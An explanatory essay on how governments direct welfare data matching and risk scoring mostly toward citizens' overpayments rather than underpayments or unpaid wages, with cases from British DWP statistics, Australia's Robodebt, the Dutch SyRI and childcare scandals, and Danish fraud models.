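# Which tasks public institutions automate, and what the choice shows about whose objectives a system serves

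## One set of records, several possible uses

Governments keep records of what people earn, what tax they pay and which benefits they draw. Public bodies increasingly use software to compare those records and choose cases for staff to look into. The comparison can show that a citizen owes the state money, for instance because a benefit office paid them too much. The same records can show that the state owes a citizen money, or that an employer owes a worker wages. The *direction of automation* is whose debt or error a system's builders set it to find: the citizen's, the state's or an employer's.

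Critics of welfare technology have argued that governments mostly build systems to find citizens' debts, and some take this as a sign that the governments' real aims differ from their announced ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, because a government could have ordinary reasons for building mostly systems of this kind. Whether the first claim supports the second depends a good deal on what the records can and can't be used for.

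### Matching, scoring and false positives

*Data matching* means comparing records that different bodies hold, to find people whose details disagree or who meet some condition. The UK's National Fraud Initiative does this on a large scale. Every two years councils, hospital trusts, police authorities and other bodies send in their files and get back a list of matches to investigate. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* uses payroll and benefit records as its example of what the software compares. Under the notice, nobody may assume fraud or error until a person has looked into the match. It also tells participating bodies to use the matches to detect "over- or underpayments", so the official description runs in both directions even though the name mentions only fraud. (That wording shows what the method can do. It is no evidence of how often anyone gets a higher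 payment out of it.)

*Risk scoring* can flag a case even when no two records disagree. Analysts fit a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes, then use it to rank current cases by how likely a chosen outcome is. Staff or software act on the highest scores first. Rotterdam ran a welfare fraud model of this kind between 2017 and 2021 that used 315 variables, according to Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*. The choice of outcome determines who ranks highest. A model fitted to past overpayments ranks people by their chance of having been overpaid, but the same method would rank them by their chance of having been underpaid if analysts fitted the model to past awards that officials later had to raise.

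Both methods produce *false positives*, people or firms that the system flags wrongly. An employer who enters December's wages in January can make an honest claimant appear to have hidden a month's pay.

### Four people in one file

A hypothetical example shows how closely related the possible uses are. Suppose a country pays low earners a monthly benefit of 800 minus half their earnings, so the benefit reaches zero at earnings of 1,600. The legal minimum wage is 12 an hour. Claimants report their earnings to the benefit office, and employers report the same earnings to the tax authority through payroll. An analyst then links the two sets of records by personal identity number.

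| Person | Reported to the benefit office | On the payroll file | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 1,000 | Receives 400, should receive 300: overpaid by 100 |
| B | 1,000 | 800 | Receives 300, should receive 400: underpaid by 100 |
| C | Has never claimed | 800 | Receives nothing, could receive 400 |
| D | Has never claimed | 1,600, for 160 hours | Earns 10 an hour, should earn 12: wages short by 320 |

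Four short queries find them:

```
A:  has a claim   AND  payroll earnings > reported earnings
B:  has a claim   AND  payroll earnings < reported earnings
C:  has no claim  AND  payroll earnings < 1600
D:  payroll earnings / hours worked < 12
```

The queries for A and B differ by one character. They use the same two columns and the same join, and an analyst who simply asked for every row where the columns disagree would get both people at once. (Official statistics may well file the two under different headings. In the UK since 2024, B's missing 100 counts as "unfulfilled eligibility" and not as an underpayment, because B and not an official supplied the wrong figure.)

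Finding C takes a little more work, because the analyst has to look for someone missing from the benefit file. This is possible only because payroll covers people who don't claim. Payroll records don't include C's savings, rent or household, any of which might matter in a real means test. So the query finds people who probably qualify, and the sensible next step is to send them a letter or a part-filled claim form, and pay only after somebody checks their eligibility.

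D's case can fail altogether, because the query divides by a number that may not be in the file. Real payroll data often have this gap. The 2024 *(Draft) Explanatory Memorandum to The Income Tax (Pay As You Earn) (Amendment)* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, explains that British employers report hours only in broad bands. It says the bands were used to help decide who could get Working Tax Credit, a benefit for people in low-paid work. For workers on zero-hours contracts or without a regular pattern, employers could choose a band called "other", which gave HMRC no information on their hours.

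A band of hours is not much use for D, because nobody could tell from the file whether the pay was lawful. Suppose D's return showed only "thirty hours a week or more". Thirty hours a week is 130 hours a month, and 1,600 over 130 hours is about 12.31 an hour, which is lawful. Over the true 160 hours, it is 10 an hour, which is unlawful.

The government did propose to fix this with draft rules that would have required employers to report the actual number of paid hours from April 2025. HMRC said the purpose was better outcomes for taxpayers and easier detection of underreported earnings, but the figures would also have supplied D's missing number. The Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT), a professional body, objected, pointing to an estimated one-off cost to business of £58 million and ongoing costs of £10 million (*Proposed HMRC powers to collect data on hours worked scrapped*, 2025).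 The government dropped the rules in January 2025, and the outcome note on HMRC's *Draft legislation* (2024) gives the burden on business as the reason. The missing column was therefore partly left over from an older question about benefits and partly the result of a new decision not to collect the figures because of that burden. An observer who knew only that nobody was running D's query could not have identified either reason.

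### Three senses of what a system is for

Suppose the ministry in the example promises to pay everyone the right amount and runs only A's query. The question "What is this system for?" then has more than one answer.

The *declared objective* is what the law, the ministry or the agency says the programme or system is for. In the example, this is correct payment. The *specified objective* is the quantity the builders set the system to find or maximise, which for A's query is overclaimed money. The *operative objective* is the aim that best explains what the institution chooses to build, fund and act on. Nobody can find it just by reading a statute or the code. The ministry may care mainly about saving money, or it may care about correct payment and have started with a query that already existed. *Objective misalignment* is a gap between the declared objective and either of the other two.

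Zajko argues that what an algorithm is optimised for often matters more than the technique it uses, and that whom it is used on matters as much for inequality as how it works. That seems right for the four-person file, where the technique is just checking whether one number is greater than another.

The distinction between official and operative goals is much older than the software. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, borrows it from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called official goals "purposely vague and general". Operative goals, on this account, specify where the money will come from and which other goals will have to go without. One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid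 customers complained while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

An easily counted measure shifted the insurer's work away from its declared aim, in a direction that happened to favour customers. This could have happened without the insurer secretly wanting to overpay. But Kerr also lists hypocrisy among the causes of such systems, where the people in charge are getting the behaviour they want, whatever they say. Hypocrisy and an honest mistake can look the same from outside.

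People who study AI alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals they should, have a similar worry. The central question in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) is whose values a system should follow and who decides. A system may fit its shareholders' goals well and still be "deeply misaligned" with the interests of other people it affects. A's query might do exactly what the ministry's finance director asked for and still not help B.

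### The argument in five steps

The critics' case, put as strictly as it will go, runs like this:

1. Institutions mostly automate the search for what citizens owe.
2. They could feasibly have automated searches in the other directions.
3. Those searches would have served the declared objective at least as well.
4. No other reason, such as law, cost, missing data or lack of staff, explains the choice.
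5. So the operative objective differs from the declared one.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several writers, whose claims don't always fit together. Gilman (2020), a law professor who has represented benefit claimants in the United States for over twenty years, supports premise 1 in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*. Gilman describes the spread of automated fraud detection among the states, many of which seem to be adopting systems that "assume criminal intent", and leans towards premise 3 in urging officials to make computers work for people instead of against them. Gilman also argues that there is little fraud to find, since less than 1 per cent of food stamp benefits go to ineligible households. Improper payments in unemployment insurance are much higher, at 10.6 per cent in 2019, though that figure includes honest mistakes as well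 as fraud. A search for overpayments will therefore look more lopsided in some programmes than in others.

Zajko agrees that surveillance of claimants has been a predominant use of the technology, but also gives premise 2 some support by noting that techniques exist for matching people with services they might otherwise miss. Zajko also quotes the scholar Maki, who takes the more pessimistic view that surveillance in the welfare system could in theory help poor people but, given its history, almost certainly won't. Anyone who accepts this has to give up premise 3, or at least hold it less firmly. On Maki's view, running the queries for B and C would be more of the same intrusion, presented more kindly.

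The United Nations press office stated the conclusion most bluntly, in a release that the civil liberties group Statewatch (2019) reposted. According to the release, the "real motives" behind digital welfare programmes are all too often to cut spending, set up intrusive surveillance and make profits for private companies.

Premise 2 holds almost trivially for B, with some follow-up work for C, and for D only where someone records the hours. Premise 3 depends on how the declared objective is worded. If a statute tells an agency to pay people what the law entitles them to, finding B serves that objective exactly as well as finding A, 100 for 100. If the statute sets up a unit to protect public money from fraud, finding B does nothing for that aim, and a unit that runs only A's query is pursuing its declared objective, not a hidden one, even if one dislikes the mandate.

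The argument depends mostly on premise 4, the claim that nothing else explains the choice. A critic can support this claim only by ruling out every rival explanation for each programme. Even then, the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, and someone may still find a better one.

A ministry that promises correct payment but searches only for overpayment has a gap between its declared and its specified objective. Anybody can establish this by comparing the promise with the query. The conclusion doesn't depend on the ministry's motive, so it doesn't require premise 4. Critics who go straight to "real motives" take on a much heavier burden of proof than they have to.

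### Two early statements

Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, made the best-known version of the complaint. In *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), he told the General Assembly that governments were building a "digital welfare state", in which data and software increasingly drive social protection. He drew on country visits and about sixty submissions from 22 governments and from organisations and individuals in 34 countries. One of his cases was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated debt notices with very high error rates.

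Alston observed that many of these systems particularly emphasized matching data to expose deception by claimants, and that the attention to fraud was sometimes "wholly disproportionate". He warned of a future in which governments match data without limit to punish the smallest irregularities of people on benefits, but carefully avoid doing the same to the well-off. He called the technologies the product of "political choices made by humans" and complained that "astonishingly little attention" had gone to how they might improve welfare. His report covers premises 1 and 3 and comes close to covering 5.

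The report draws on submissions and case studies rather than a count, however, and Alston conceded that it focused on risks because the benefits already had plenty of advocates. Alston also wrote that the emphasis on finding fraud and error is "unsurprising" because they can involve very large sums, a rival explanation that a critic who relies on premise 4 has to address.

The other early statement, *Predicting Financial Crime* (Clifton, Lavigne and Tseng, 2017), mapped the risk of financial crime across the United States. It objected that predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime is likely so that police can patrol there, overwhelmingly targets street crime. Its own system, "White Collar Crime Risk Zones", used records of financial wrongdoing back to 1964 from FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms, and placed each incident at the address of the person or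 firm responsible. Clifton and colleagues added the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organisations. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the chance of financial crime in each small square of the country, with a reported accuracy of 90.12 per cent. Other models predicted the type of offence and the likely fine. The system also averaged the faces of 7,000 corporate executives to produce a picture of the typical suspect for each zone.

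The New Inquiry, the magazine that published the map, said that ordinary predictive policing apps criminalise poverty and that this one "criminalizes wealth". In BuzzFeed News' *This app alerts you to white collar wrongdoing*, Sam Lavigne called the project "both a troll and totally sincere" and admitted that financial crime isn't tied to places.

That admission affects how much the map can prove. So does the accuracy figure, which means little unless we know how common the offences are. If nine squares in ten have no offences, a model that never flags anything is 90 per cent accurate. The map shows that people outside government could apply standard policing methods to bankers, which makes the current focus of policing look like a choice. But it gives no reason to think that police patrolling those blocks would catch any fraud, and premise 3 holds only if the alternative works.

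## What official accounts count as an error

In the four-person file, British official statistics would count A's extra 100 as an error but not B's missing 100. That choice matters to whose objectives a system serves, because it is easier to win a budget for chasing a loss that already has a published figure.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to about 24.3 million people in Great Britain, publishes yearly estimates of both overpayments and underpayments. Its accounts go to the National Audit Office (NAO), an independent body that checks government spending for Parliament. According to the NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP has to pay claimants and pensioners on time and in full, in accordance with legislation. If that is the declared objective, paying a claimant too little would seem to be as clearly an error as paying too much.

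### The figures for 2025-26

The Department for Work and Pensions covers the year in two publications. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) includes overpayments, but only those underpayments that officials caused. *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) covers the extra money that existing claimants could have got by reporting their circumstances correctly.

| What went wrong | Estimate | Share of spending | In the fraud and error statistics? | The NAO's view |
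|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment, suspected fraud | £6.8bn | 2.2% | Yes | Irregular |
| Overpayment, claimant's mistake | £2.0bn | 0.6% | Yes | Irregular |
| Overpayment, officials' mistake | £1.1bn | 0.4% | Yes | Irregular |
| Underpayment, officials' mistake | £1.2bn | 0.4% | Yes | Irregular |
| Unfulfilled eligibility | £3.7bn | 1.2% | Not since 2024 | Regular |

Auditors call spending "irregular" when it doesn't conform to what Parliament intended. Overpayments come to £9.9 billion, or 3.2 per cent of spending, about eight times the official figure for underpayments. Adding unfulfilled eligibility back into underpayments reduces the ratio to about two to one.

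Both publications use the same fieldwork. According to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), specialist staff reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims, about 0.05 per cent of the claims in payment for the benefits measured that year. They gathered the information DWP already held on each claimant, interviewed the claimant and looked for discrepancies. DWP therefore finds A and B by the same procedure and separates them afterwards, when staff decide whether the claimant was paid too much or too little and who caused the discrepancy.

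Those decisions can greatly change the reported error rate. In 2023-24 DWP classed payments to claimants who never responded to a review as fraud unless it found evidence suggesting otherwise. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2024) lists this as the second-largest category of overpayment in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. A year later the Universal Credit overpayment rate fell from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent. Most of that fall came from fewer claimants failing to engage, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2025), so much of the improvement concerned people whose fraud nobody had established.

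The headline figure also leaves out some money that the state overpaid. In Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, DWP excluded £1.03 billion that went to people whose needs had lessened but who it judged couldn't reasonably be expected to know they should report the change. That is more than the £660 million of PIP overpayments it did count, so the definitions don't simply maximise the state's reported losses.

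People like C, who never claim, appear in neither publication because the reviewers sample only people who are receiving a payment. DWP publishes its estimates of take-up in a third series, *Income-related benefits: estimates of take-up*, but that series doesn't cover missing claims for PIP, a disability benefit that is not income-related.

An outside estimate of non-take-up comes from Policy in Practice, a company that sells benefit calculators and tools for finding people who miss out. *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimates that £24.1 billion in support would go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025-26. The estimate combines local data, administrative definitions and answers to freedom of information requests with assumptions about who qualifies.

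This number is much looser than DWP's. It includes Council Tax Support, which councils run, and cheaper broadband and water tariffs, which aren't DWP benefits. The authors changed several methods after the previous edition, so the rise from that edition's £22.7 billion doesn't measure growth. For the benefits they could compare, the total rose from £17.3 billion to £20 billion. They acknowledge gaps in the data, and the company has a commercial interest in a large figure.

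Even so, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the main comparison. Overpayments exceed official underpayments and unfulfilled eligibility together by £5.0 billion. If unclaimed DWP benefits are worth more than that, the system pays out too little on balance. Ghelani and colleagues report that unclaimed Universal Credit alone rose by £2.1 billion, or 23.4 per cent, which implies a total of roughly £11 billion, more than twice the £5.0 billion gap.

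### The 2024 reclassification

From 2005-06 to 2022-23, DWP's fraud and error statistics included underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes. After a planned review to bring the statistics closer to benefit law, DWP concluded that these weren't underpayments. In May 2024 it removed them and began publishing them separately as "unfulfilled eligibility".

DWP's most senior official announced the change to the chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee. Schofield (2024), in *Fraud and error estimates and unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*, reported that underpayments under the new definition fell from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent of spending, like for like, while unfulfilled eligibility rose from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. So the official underpayment rate fell in a year when claimants as a group missed out on more.

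DWP also asked the National Audit Office (NAO) to exclude the same money from its audit opinion. In July 2024 the NAO declined because it didn't have enough evidence to change its view, and it asked for more. It agreed a year later, after DWP supplied further legal evidence.

A benefit award is a decision about the facts as they stood when officials made it. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a claimant whose circumstances later change doesn't automatically become entitled to more. Officials must first supersede the old decision, meaning replace it with a new one. The new decision normally takes effect from the day officials make it or the day the claimant applied for it. Until then, DWP is paying what the law requires, even if the claimant's new circumstances would justify a higher award.

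The Upper Tribunal's *WML v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026) shows how harsh this rule can be. A woman on Income Support, an older means-tested benefit, would have qualified for a severe disability premium if her adult son hadn't lived with her. He moved out in March 2017, and both sides agreed that she then met the conditions. DWP learned of the move five years later. The judge decided that she wasn't entitled to the premium for any of the disputed period, which ran to February 2022. Both sides accepted that her reasons for not reporting the move were legally irrelevant. The judge wrote that Parliament had "largely placed the burden on applicants" to raise such matters.

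DWP's reading of the law is therefore right for a case like hers, but it has an odd consequence. When a claimant forgets to report a change, it counts as an error if it costs the state money, but as ordinary spending if it costs the claimant money. DWP told the National Audit Office (NAO) that it keeps claimants' overpayments in the statistics because it has to identify and recover the debt. The NAO gives a better reason: a person who is overpaid is receiving money the law doesn't allow, while someone who hasn't reported a change that would raise their award is receiving what the law currently allows. The statistics now treat the two cases differently because the law does.

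The new definition suits an auditor checking whether DWP has spent money lawfully, but it is a poor guide to whether people get the amounts their circumstances call for, because it leaves out about three-quarters of the shortfall among existing claimants. In the four-person file, B now counts, like C, as someone who could have more money but hasn't yet asked for it properly.

### When DWP already holds the missing fact

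The argument that DWP can't pay until somebody gives it the necessary information is strongest where only the claimant has that information. PIP and Disability Living Allowance (DLA), an older disability benefit now open to new claims only for children, account for £1.66 billion of the £3.7 billion. DWP attributes all of that £1.66 billion to people who needed more help, or whose condition had got worse, and who hadn't told the department. Payroll files and benefit records wouldn't show either change.

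The argument is much weaker where the missing fact is another benefit that DWP itself pays. Universal Credit includes extra amounts for people who also receive certain other benefits. For instance, a parent whose child gets DLA is usually entitled to a disabled child element, which at the higher rate was worth £456.89 a month in 2023-24. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit and ‘relevant benefits’* (2024), a charity's briefing based on cases from benefits advisers, reports that DWP awards the DLA but doesn't add the extra amount to the parent's Universal Credit, and expects the parent to report the award. One mother in the briefing had assumed that any change would happen automatically because both benefits came from DWP.

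The law for these parents differs from the law in the Income Support case. Under the 2013 regulations on Universal Credit decisions, the extra money runs from the start of the DLA award, and the usual rules on late reporting don't apply. DWP's justification for the reclassification, that claimants have no entitlement until they report, doesn't fit well here. A new decision reaches back to the first day of the DLA award, so the missing money looks a lot like a debt, although a defender of DWP could reply that none of it is due until the parent prompts that decision. The 1998 Act also lets the department make a new decision on its own initiative, so it needn't wait for the parent when the fact is already in its files.

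The sums can be large for a family. A father in the Child Poverty Action Group briefing received £22,532 in arrears after an adviser spotted the gap. A mother needed five months to get hers, and job centre staff wrongly told her that she couldn't have arrears because the DLA had ended. The seven cases show that the problem occurs even when nobody disputes the facts, but not how common it is, because advisers chose which cases to send in. One council's welfare rights team had helped 67 such claimants by searching council tax records for families with both benefits.

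DWP's own statistics suggest that the problem isn't confined to a few families. Unreported changes in other DWP benefits and unreported housing costs are the two main sources of unfulfilled eligibility in Universal Credit, and together they make up more than half of the £1.29 billion total. The benefits category includes claimants who started to receive another benefit as well as those whose other benefit shrank or stopped, so the total can't be read as the amount that DWP would have to backdate.

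In Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, the same kind of missed payment can be counted in either category. The benefit includes an extra amount for severe disability, which depends partly on whether the pensioner gets another qualifying benefit. Failure to receive this amount accounts for about half of the £130 million of unfulfilled eligibility in Pension Credit. It is also the main cause of the £80 million of Pension Credit that DWP records as underpaid through official error.

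DWP counts a mistake as an official error only if nobody outside the department "materially contributed" to it. A pensioner's failure to mention a benefit that DWP is already paying can be enough to take the case out of that category, though the extra amount also depends on who lives with the pensioner, which DWP may not know. The DWP methodology even puts some people who reported a change promptly, and are waiting for staff to process it, under a heading meant for claimants who haven't reported. This is strange, because they have done what the law asks of them.

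The National Audit Office (NAO) tested a sample of these classifications and disagreed with some, though not enough to affect the total materially. It has objected for years to how DWP classifies some overpayments. When a claimant fails to declare income from another DWP benefit and is overpaid as a result, DWP sometimes calls this the claimant's error. The NAO thinks it should be an official error, because DWP's own records show what else it pays that person. These cases came to £62 million in 2025-26. Applying the same principle to money that claimants are missing would move part of unfulfilled eligibility back into official underpayment. That part would be a minority of the £3.7 billion, given how much of the total comes from worsening health, but it is the part DWP could find by querying its own records.

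### What the auditors look at

In July 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO) qualified its opinion on the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts for the 38th year in a row, formally reporting that there was too much fraud and error for the spending to count as regular. The qualification excludes State Pension, because its error rate is low, and also excludes unfulfilled eligibility. The NAO still publishes the figure for unfulfilled eligibility as "relevant to understanding the overall performance of the benefits system". The year before, it said more bluntly that these payments still form part of the level of error in the system.

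Even with the reclassification, DWP has not received a clean audit opinion. Overpayments and official underpayments, excluding State Pension, came to about £10.5 billion in 2025-26, or 6.5 per cent of the relevant spending. With unfulfilled eligibility the total would have been about £14.1 billion, or 8.7 per cent. The NAO's threshold is 1 per cent, so DWP would have failed either way. The difference could matter later, because the NAO now thinks that 1 per cent cannot be met under the present benefit system and is considering a higher threshold, which DWP would be closer to meeting at 6.5 per cent than at 8.7 per cent.

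DWP narrowed its focus before it reclassified the money. Its plan for fighting fraud came out in May 2022, two years before the reclassification, and the National Audit Office points out that the plan contained no actions on unfulfilled eligibility. It also had none on honest mistakes by officials or claimants. DWP forecast overpayments but not underpayments. Its earlier strategies had often come with targets for both, but it had dropped targets for fraud and error altogether by 2017-18.

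Auditors can narrow their focus as well. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (October 2025) examines whether DWP gets value for money from its work on fraud and error. It has one sentence on underpayments: "Our work did not cover benefit underpayments." The title makes this scope plain, and the NAO had published the unfulfilled eligibility figure only three months earlier, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding anything.

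The government has set aside £6.7 billion for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to tackle fraud and error between 2020-21 and 2028-29. DWP has mostly spent it on case reviews, counter-fraud staff and data analytics. It judges this work mainly by the benefit spending it saves, meaning past overpayments found plus future ones prevented. If a reviewer finds that a claimant should get more and raises the award, that adds nothing to the savings. The National Audit Office found that DWP had beaten its savings targets two years running, but this doesn't show whether the same money would have corrected more mistakes if DWP had spent some of it on looking for underpayments.

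In December 2025, the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee opened a hearing on overpayments by promising to challenge DWP on underpayments and unfulfilled eligibility too. In its report the following February, the committee called unfulfilled eligibility a growing problem, according to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*. It recommended that DWP evaluate how well it encourages claimants to report changes. That would help people whose health has worsened, but would do less for parents waiting for DWP to notice a benefit that it had awarded.

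### The American definition

The United States uses a broader official category, the improper payment. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 defines this as a payment that an agency shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount, expressly including underpayments. The federal government's *Disability Insurance (DI)* page, for example, splits its estimates into proper payments, overpayments, underpayments, technically improper payments and unknown payments. It gives a payment accuracy rate of 98.0 per cent on $149.7 billion of spending in the 2026 financial year, which leaves about $3.0 billion in the other categories combined.

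The American definition applies only to payments, so it doesn't cover non-take-up. C has never applied and has received no payment, and is therefore missing from the American figures as well as DWP's. B's position is less certain. Whether an award is wrong depends on the programme's rules, and a programme that gave no entitlement until the claimant reported a change could reach the same result as the British one.

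Under the US federal definition, the improper payment rate for unemployment insurance that Gilman cites includes money that claimants should have received and didn't. A high rate therefore doesn't measure only what claimants have wrongly taken.

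## Automated detection of benefit debts and fraud

The critics' first premise is that institutions mostly automate the search for what citizens owe, and there is a good deal of evidence for this in welfare. The best-known systems in Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain all look for people who may have been overpaid benefits.

Those systems are a skewed sample, though. Most of them became well known because they hurt people and reached courts or parliaments, while a letter telling people they could claim more gives them no reason to sue. A list of scandals can show that searches for debt are common, but not that they outnumber searches for people who could claim more. Budgets, savings targets and lists of models in development are better evidence, because they also cover systems that never make the news.

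### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia ran in several versions between 2015 and 2020. The benefits agency compared the earnings people had reported to it with those on their tax records, and demanded money from people whose figures didn't match. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the scheme aimed to save A$4.77 billion through debt recovery and cheaper administration. It needed only to match two sets of records and do a division, which required no machine learning.

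The trouble came from averaging income. Australian benefits depended on what a claimant earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a whole year. To compare the two, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the claimant had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays 600 a fortnight minus half of any earnings. (The real Australian rules were more complicated.) Someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. They then lose the job and claim for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, accurately reporting no earnings. They correctly receive 600 each time, or 7,800 in all.

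The tax office has 26,000 on record for the year, which averages to 1,000 a fortnight. The benefit on earnings of 1,000 would have been 100, not 600. The calculation therefore gives an overpayment of 500 a fortnight, or 6,500 in total, for a person who reported everything honestly and owes nothing.

For any honest claimant, the false debt is:

```
sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of
    benefit(actual earnings) - benefit(annual earnings / 26)
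```

This sum is zero if earnings never change. But people tend to claim benefits in the parts of the year when they earn least, so their actual earnings in those fortnights are usually below their annual average, and the sum is usually positive. The method itself was therefore biased towards finding debts, regardless of how the results were later used.

The agency put the burden of proof on the recipient, when it could have used the average only as a reason to ask questions. As Moynihan describes it, people got a letter with no phone number and no dates for the alleged overpayment, and had to respond through a website. If they didn't respond after several notices, the agency registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed the rest to private collectors. Some people admitted the debt by accident, because the text explaining that clicking "Next" meant consent was at the bottom of a page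 they had only skimmed.

### Underpayments in the same match

Averaging would have been just as bad at finding underpayments. Suppose a student earns 500 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year, then goes abroad and neither earns nor claims anything. Their income averages 250 a fortnight over the year, so the same formula would wrongly indicate that the agency had underpaid them by 125 a fortnight, or 1,625 in all.

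Staff can still use the annual figure to prove some errors without averaging it. If someone reported earning 15,000 while on benefit, and tax records show only 12,000 for the entire year, they over-reported by at least 3,000, whenever they earned it. Under the rule above, they may have lost about 1,500 in benefit. Staff would still need to check that no employer had left pay off the tax record. This is firmer evidence than Robodebt had for many of its debts, because an annual total above the reported figure doesn't prove an error if the person was on benefit for only part of the year.

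So the second premise, that a search for underpayments was feasible, holds for at least some of the people in Australia's match. It is less clear whether the agency ever made such a search or paid anyone arrears. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) describes a system designed to chase overpayments, and Moynihan's account covers the notices, the website and the collectors but doesn't mention arrears. This is only weak evidence that none were paid, since someone writing about a debt scandal has little reason to look for them. It is fair to conclude that finding underpayments was not part of the scheme's stated purpose and that any arrears paid would have been incidental.

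### Robodebt in court

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. The law made benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the proposal that went to Cabinet left out both averaging and the need to change the law.

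Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero, according to Moynihan. Lawyers Weekly's *Largest class action settlement in Australian history poised for approval* gives the size of the first class action settlement, in 2020, as A$1.2 billion, while iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* gives A$1.8 billion, probably because they count cancelled debts differently. Much of either total was people getting their own money back. Services Australia, which pays benefits, puts the settlement payments distributed in 2022 at only about A$112 million in *New robodebt class action settlement*.

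The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement. It adds A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the package at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, about half of what it was supposed to save.

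Robodebt thus failed even at collecting money that people owed. Moynihan reports that the government measured success by gross savings, not accuracy, and that senior officials knew how much ministers wanted those savings. By that measure, the invented debt of 6,500 would count as a success until somebody overturned it. This looks a lot like the case of Kerr's insurance clerks, in which people also pursued an easily counted number instead of the declared aim. Here, though, the number favoured the institution, and lawyers had warned the institution in advance.

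Services Australia has since been slow to use machine learning to detect benefit debts and fraud. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the agency's projects were a "long, long way" from ready for live use.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare scandal

The Netherlands built a broader system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI, or "system risk indication"), which let the tax authority, welfare bodies, municipalities, police and others combine their records to find suspicious cases. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses the law's explanatory memorandum to reconstruct how SyRI worked.

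The participating bodies first chose a set of indicators, called a risk model. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names and addresses with codes, combined the files and compared them with the indicators. It restored the identities of the people who matched and sent their details to the ministry, which examined them further. SyRI's builders designed it to find people or companies "worth investigating" for possible fraud, unlawful use or breaking the law.

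That definition covered companies, so on paper the ministry could have used SyRI against an employer. But the actual risk models were secret. The government published only a few example indicators, and those that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list all describe people hiding something that would reduce their benefits:

- two people who live together but report different addresses
- a bank balance that rises sharply within a year
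- several garages and a history of owning several vehicles

The first two have obvious opposites. Someone who stops sharing a home may qualify for more benefit, as the woman in the British Income Support case would have if she had reported that her son had moved out, and so may someone whose savings have fallen sharply. Searching for these people would take the same kinds of data, though anyone who objects to the state reading bank balances will probably object whether the aim is to cut a benefit or raise it.

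In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Both sides agreed that the system interfered with privacy, so the judges had to decide whether the state had justified the interference. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that using new technology for it made sense, but found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy. The ruling therefore doesn't support critics who say that the state should have been looking for unclaimed benefits instead of fraud. A system that used the same data in the same secrecy to find unclaimed benefits could have had similar legal problems.

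The childcare benefits scandal involved a different Dutch system. The tax authority's benefits office scored childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were wrong, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The office also demanded back a whole year's benefit over small paperwork mistakes, which left many thousands of parents with debts they couldn't pay. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

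The Dutch affair and Robodebt, which Moynihan compares, did similar political damage, but their software did different jobs. Robodebt's formula produced the debts, while the Dutch model chose whom staff would check. The huge Dutch debts came from the repayment rule and the people enforcing it. If the office had made repayments proportionate to families' mistakes, the model would still have singled out foreigners unfairly, but the families it picked would have owed much less.

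### A Danish model for finding partners

Danish officials have gone further with risk scoring. The British benefits department told the National Audit Office that Denmark has around 100 machine-learning models to help tackle fraud. It cited Denmark as an example of what a government can do after spending three to four years making its records accurate and compatible.

Denmark's main payments agency, Udbetaling Danmark, used a model called "Really Single" to predict which people who claim as single actually live with a partner, according to a 2024 Amnesty International investigation. The model thus detects undeclared relationships that would lower the benefit. Analysts could build a similar model to detect the opposite mistake, where the agency pays someone at a couple's rate although they now live alone.

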